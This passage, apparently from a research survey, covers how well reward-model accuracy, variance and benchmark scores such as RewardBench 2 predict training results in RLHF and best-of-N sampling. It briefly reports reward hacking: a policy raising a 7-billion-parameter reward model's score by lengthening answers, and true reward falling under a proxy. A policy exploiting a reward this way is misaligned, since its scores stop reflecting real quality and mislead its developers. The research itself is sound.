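| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

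Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could start to fall.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and the researchers built one of them to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The table also shows that accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. The proxy with 76.2% accuracy on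 UltraFeedback was right only 58.7% of the time on the responses it would have to score in training. The labels had no choice noise, so noise can't explain the difference.

High variance is not enough. In another experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Pukdee and colleagues found that large reward gaps also make a reward easier to learn from comparisons.

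*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes a measure of accuracy that accounts for how much each ranking error would harm training, since some errors are harmless or even speed up learning. This measure usually predicted a policy's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### What benchmark scores predict

Many benchmarks avoid the noise ceiling by using responses whose quality someone can check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. A separate set of questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, tests whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the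 right ones, which can't be determined from the ranking alone. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% overall.

These scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the average test performance of the responses it chose was 0.87.

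Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train a policy from the same starting model, which had an average test score of 54.1. Very low benchmark scores were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about level with the 60.3 that the starting model reached with DPO. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or had learned from different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores failed to improve the policy.

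Other studies also find that a reward model's high benchmark score doesn't reliably predict good training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Nemotron-Cascade* concludes that such weaknesses matter more than RewardBench scores.

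Some newer benchmarks appear to predict training results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly than those of other benchmarks with results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO. In *R-Align*, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with performance after RLHF, while a score that also assessed the reward model's reasoning reached 0.95. The HelpSteer3 accuracies spanned only three percentage points, so they could hardly distinguish good reward models from bad ones. In all three cases, the researchers who designed the measure also chose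 the tests of the trained policies, and a benchmark will predict results better on tasks that resemble it.

A single score also can't describe how a policy will change. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tries to predict how far, and in which direction, an edit to the reward model will move each behaviour of a particular policy. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who find a high-scoring reward model repeat its training method with their own base model and prompts, rather than train a policy on the finished model.
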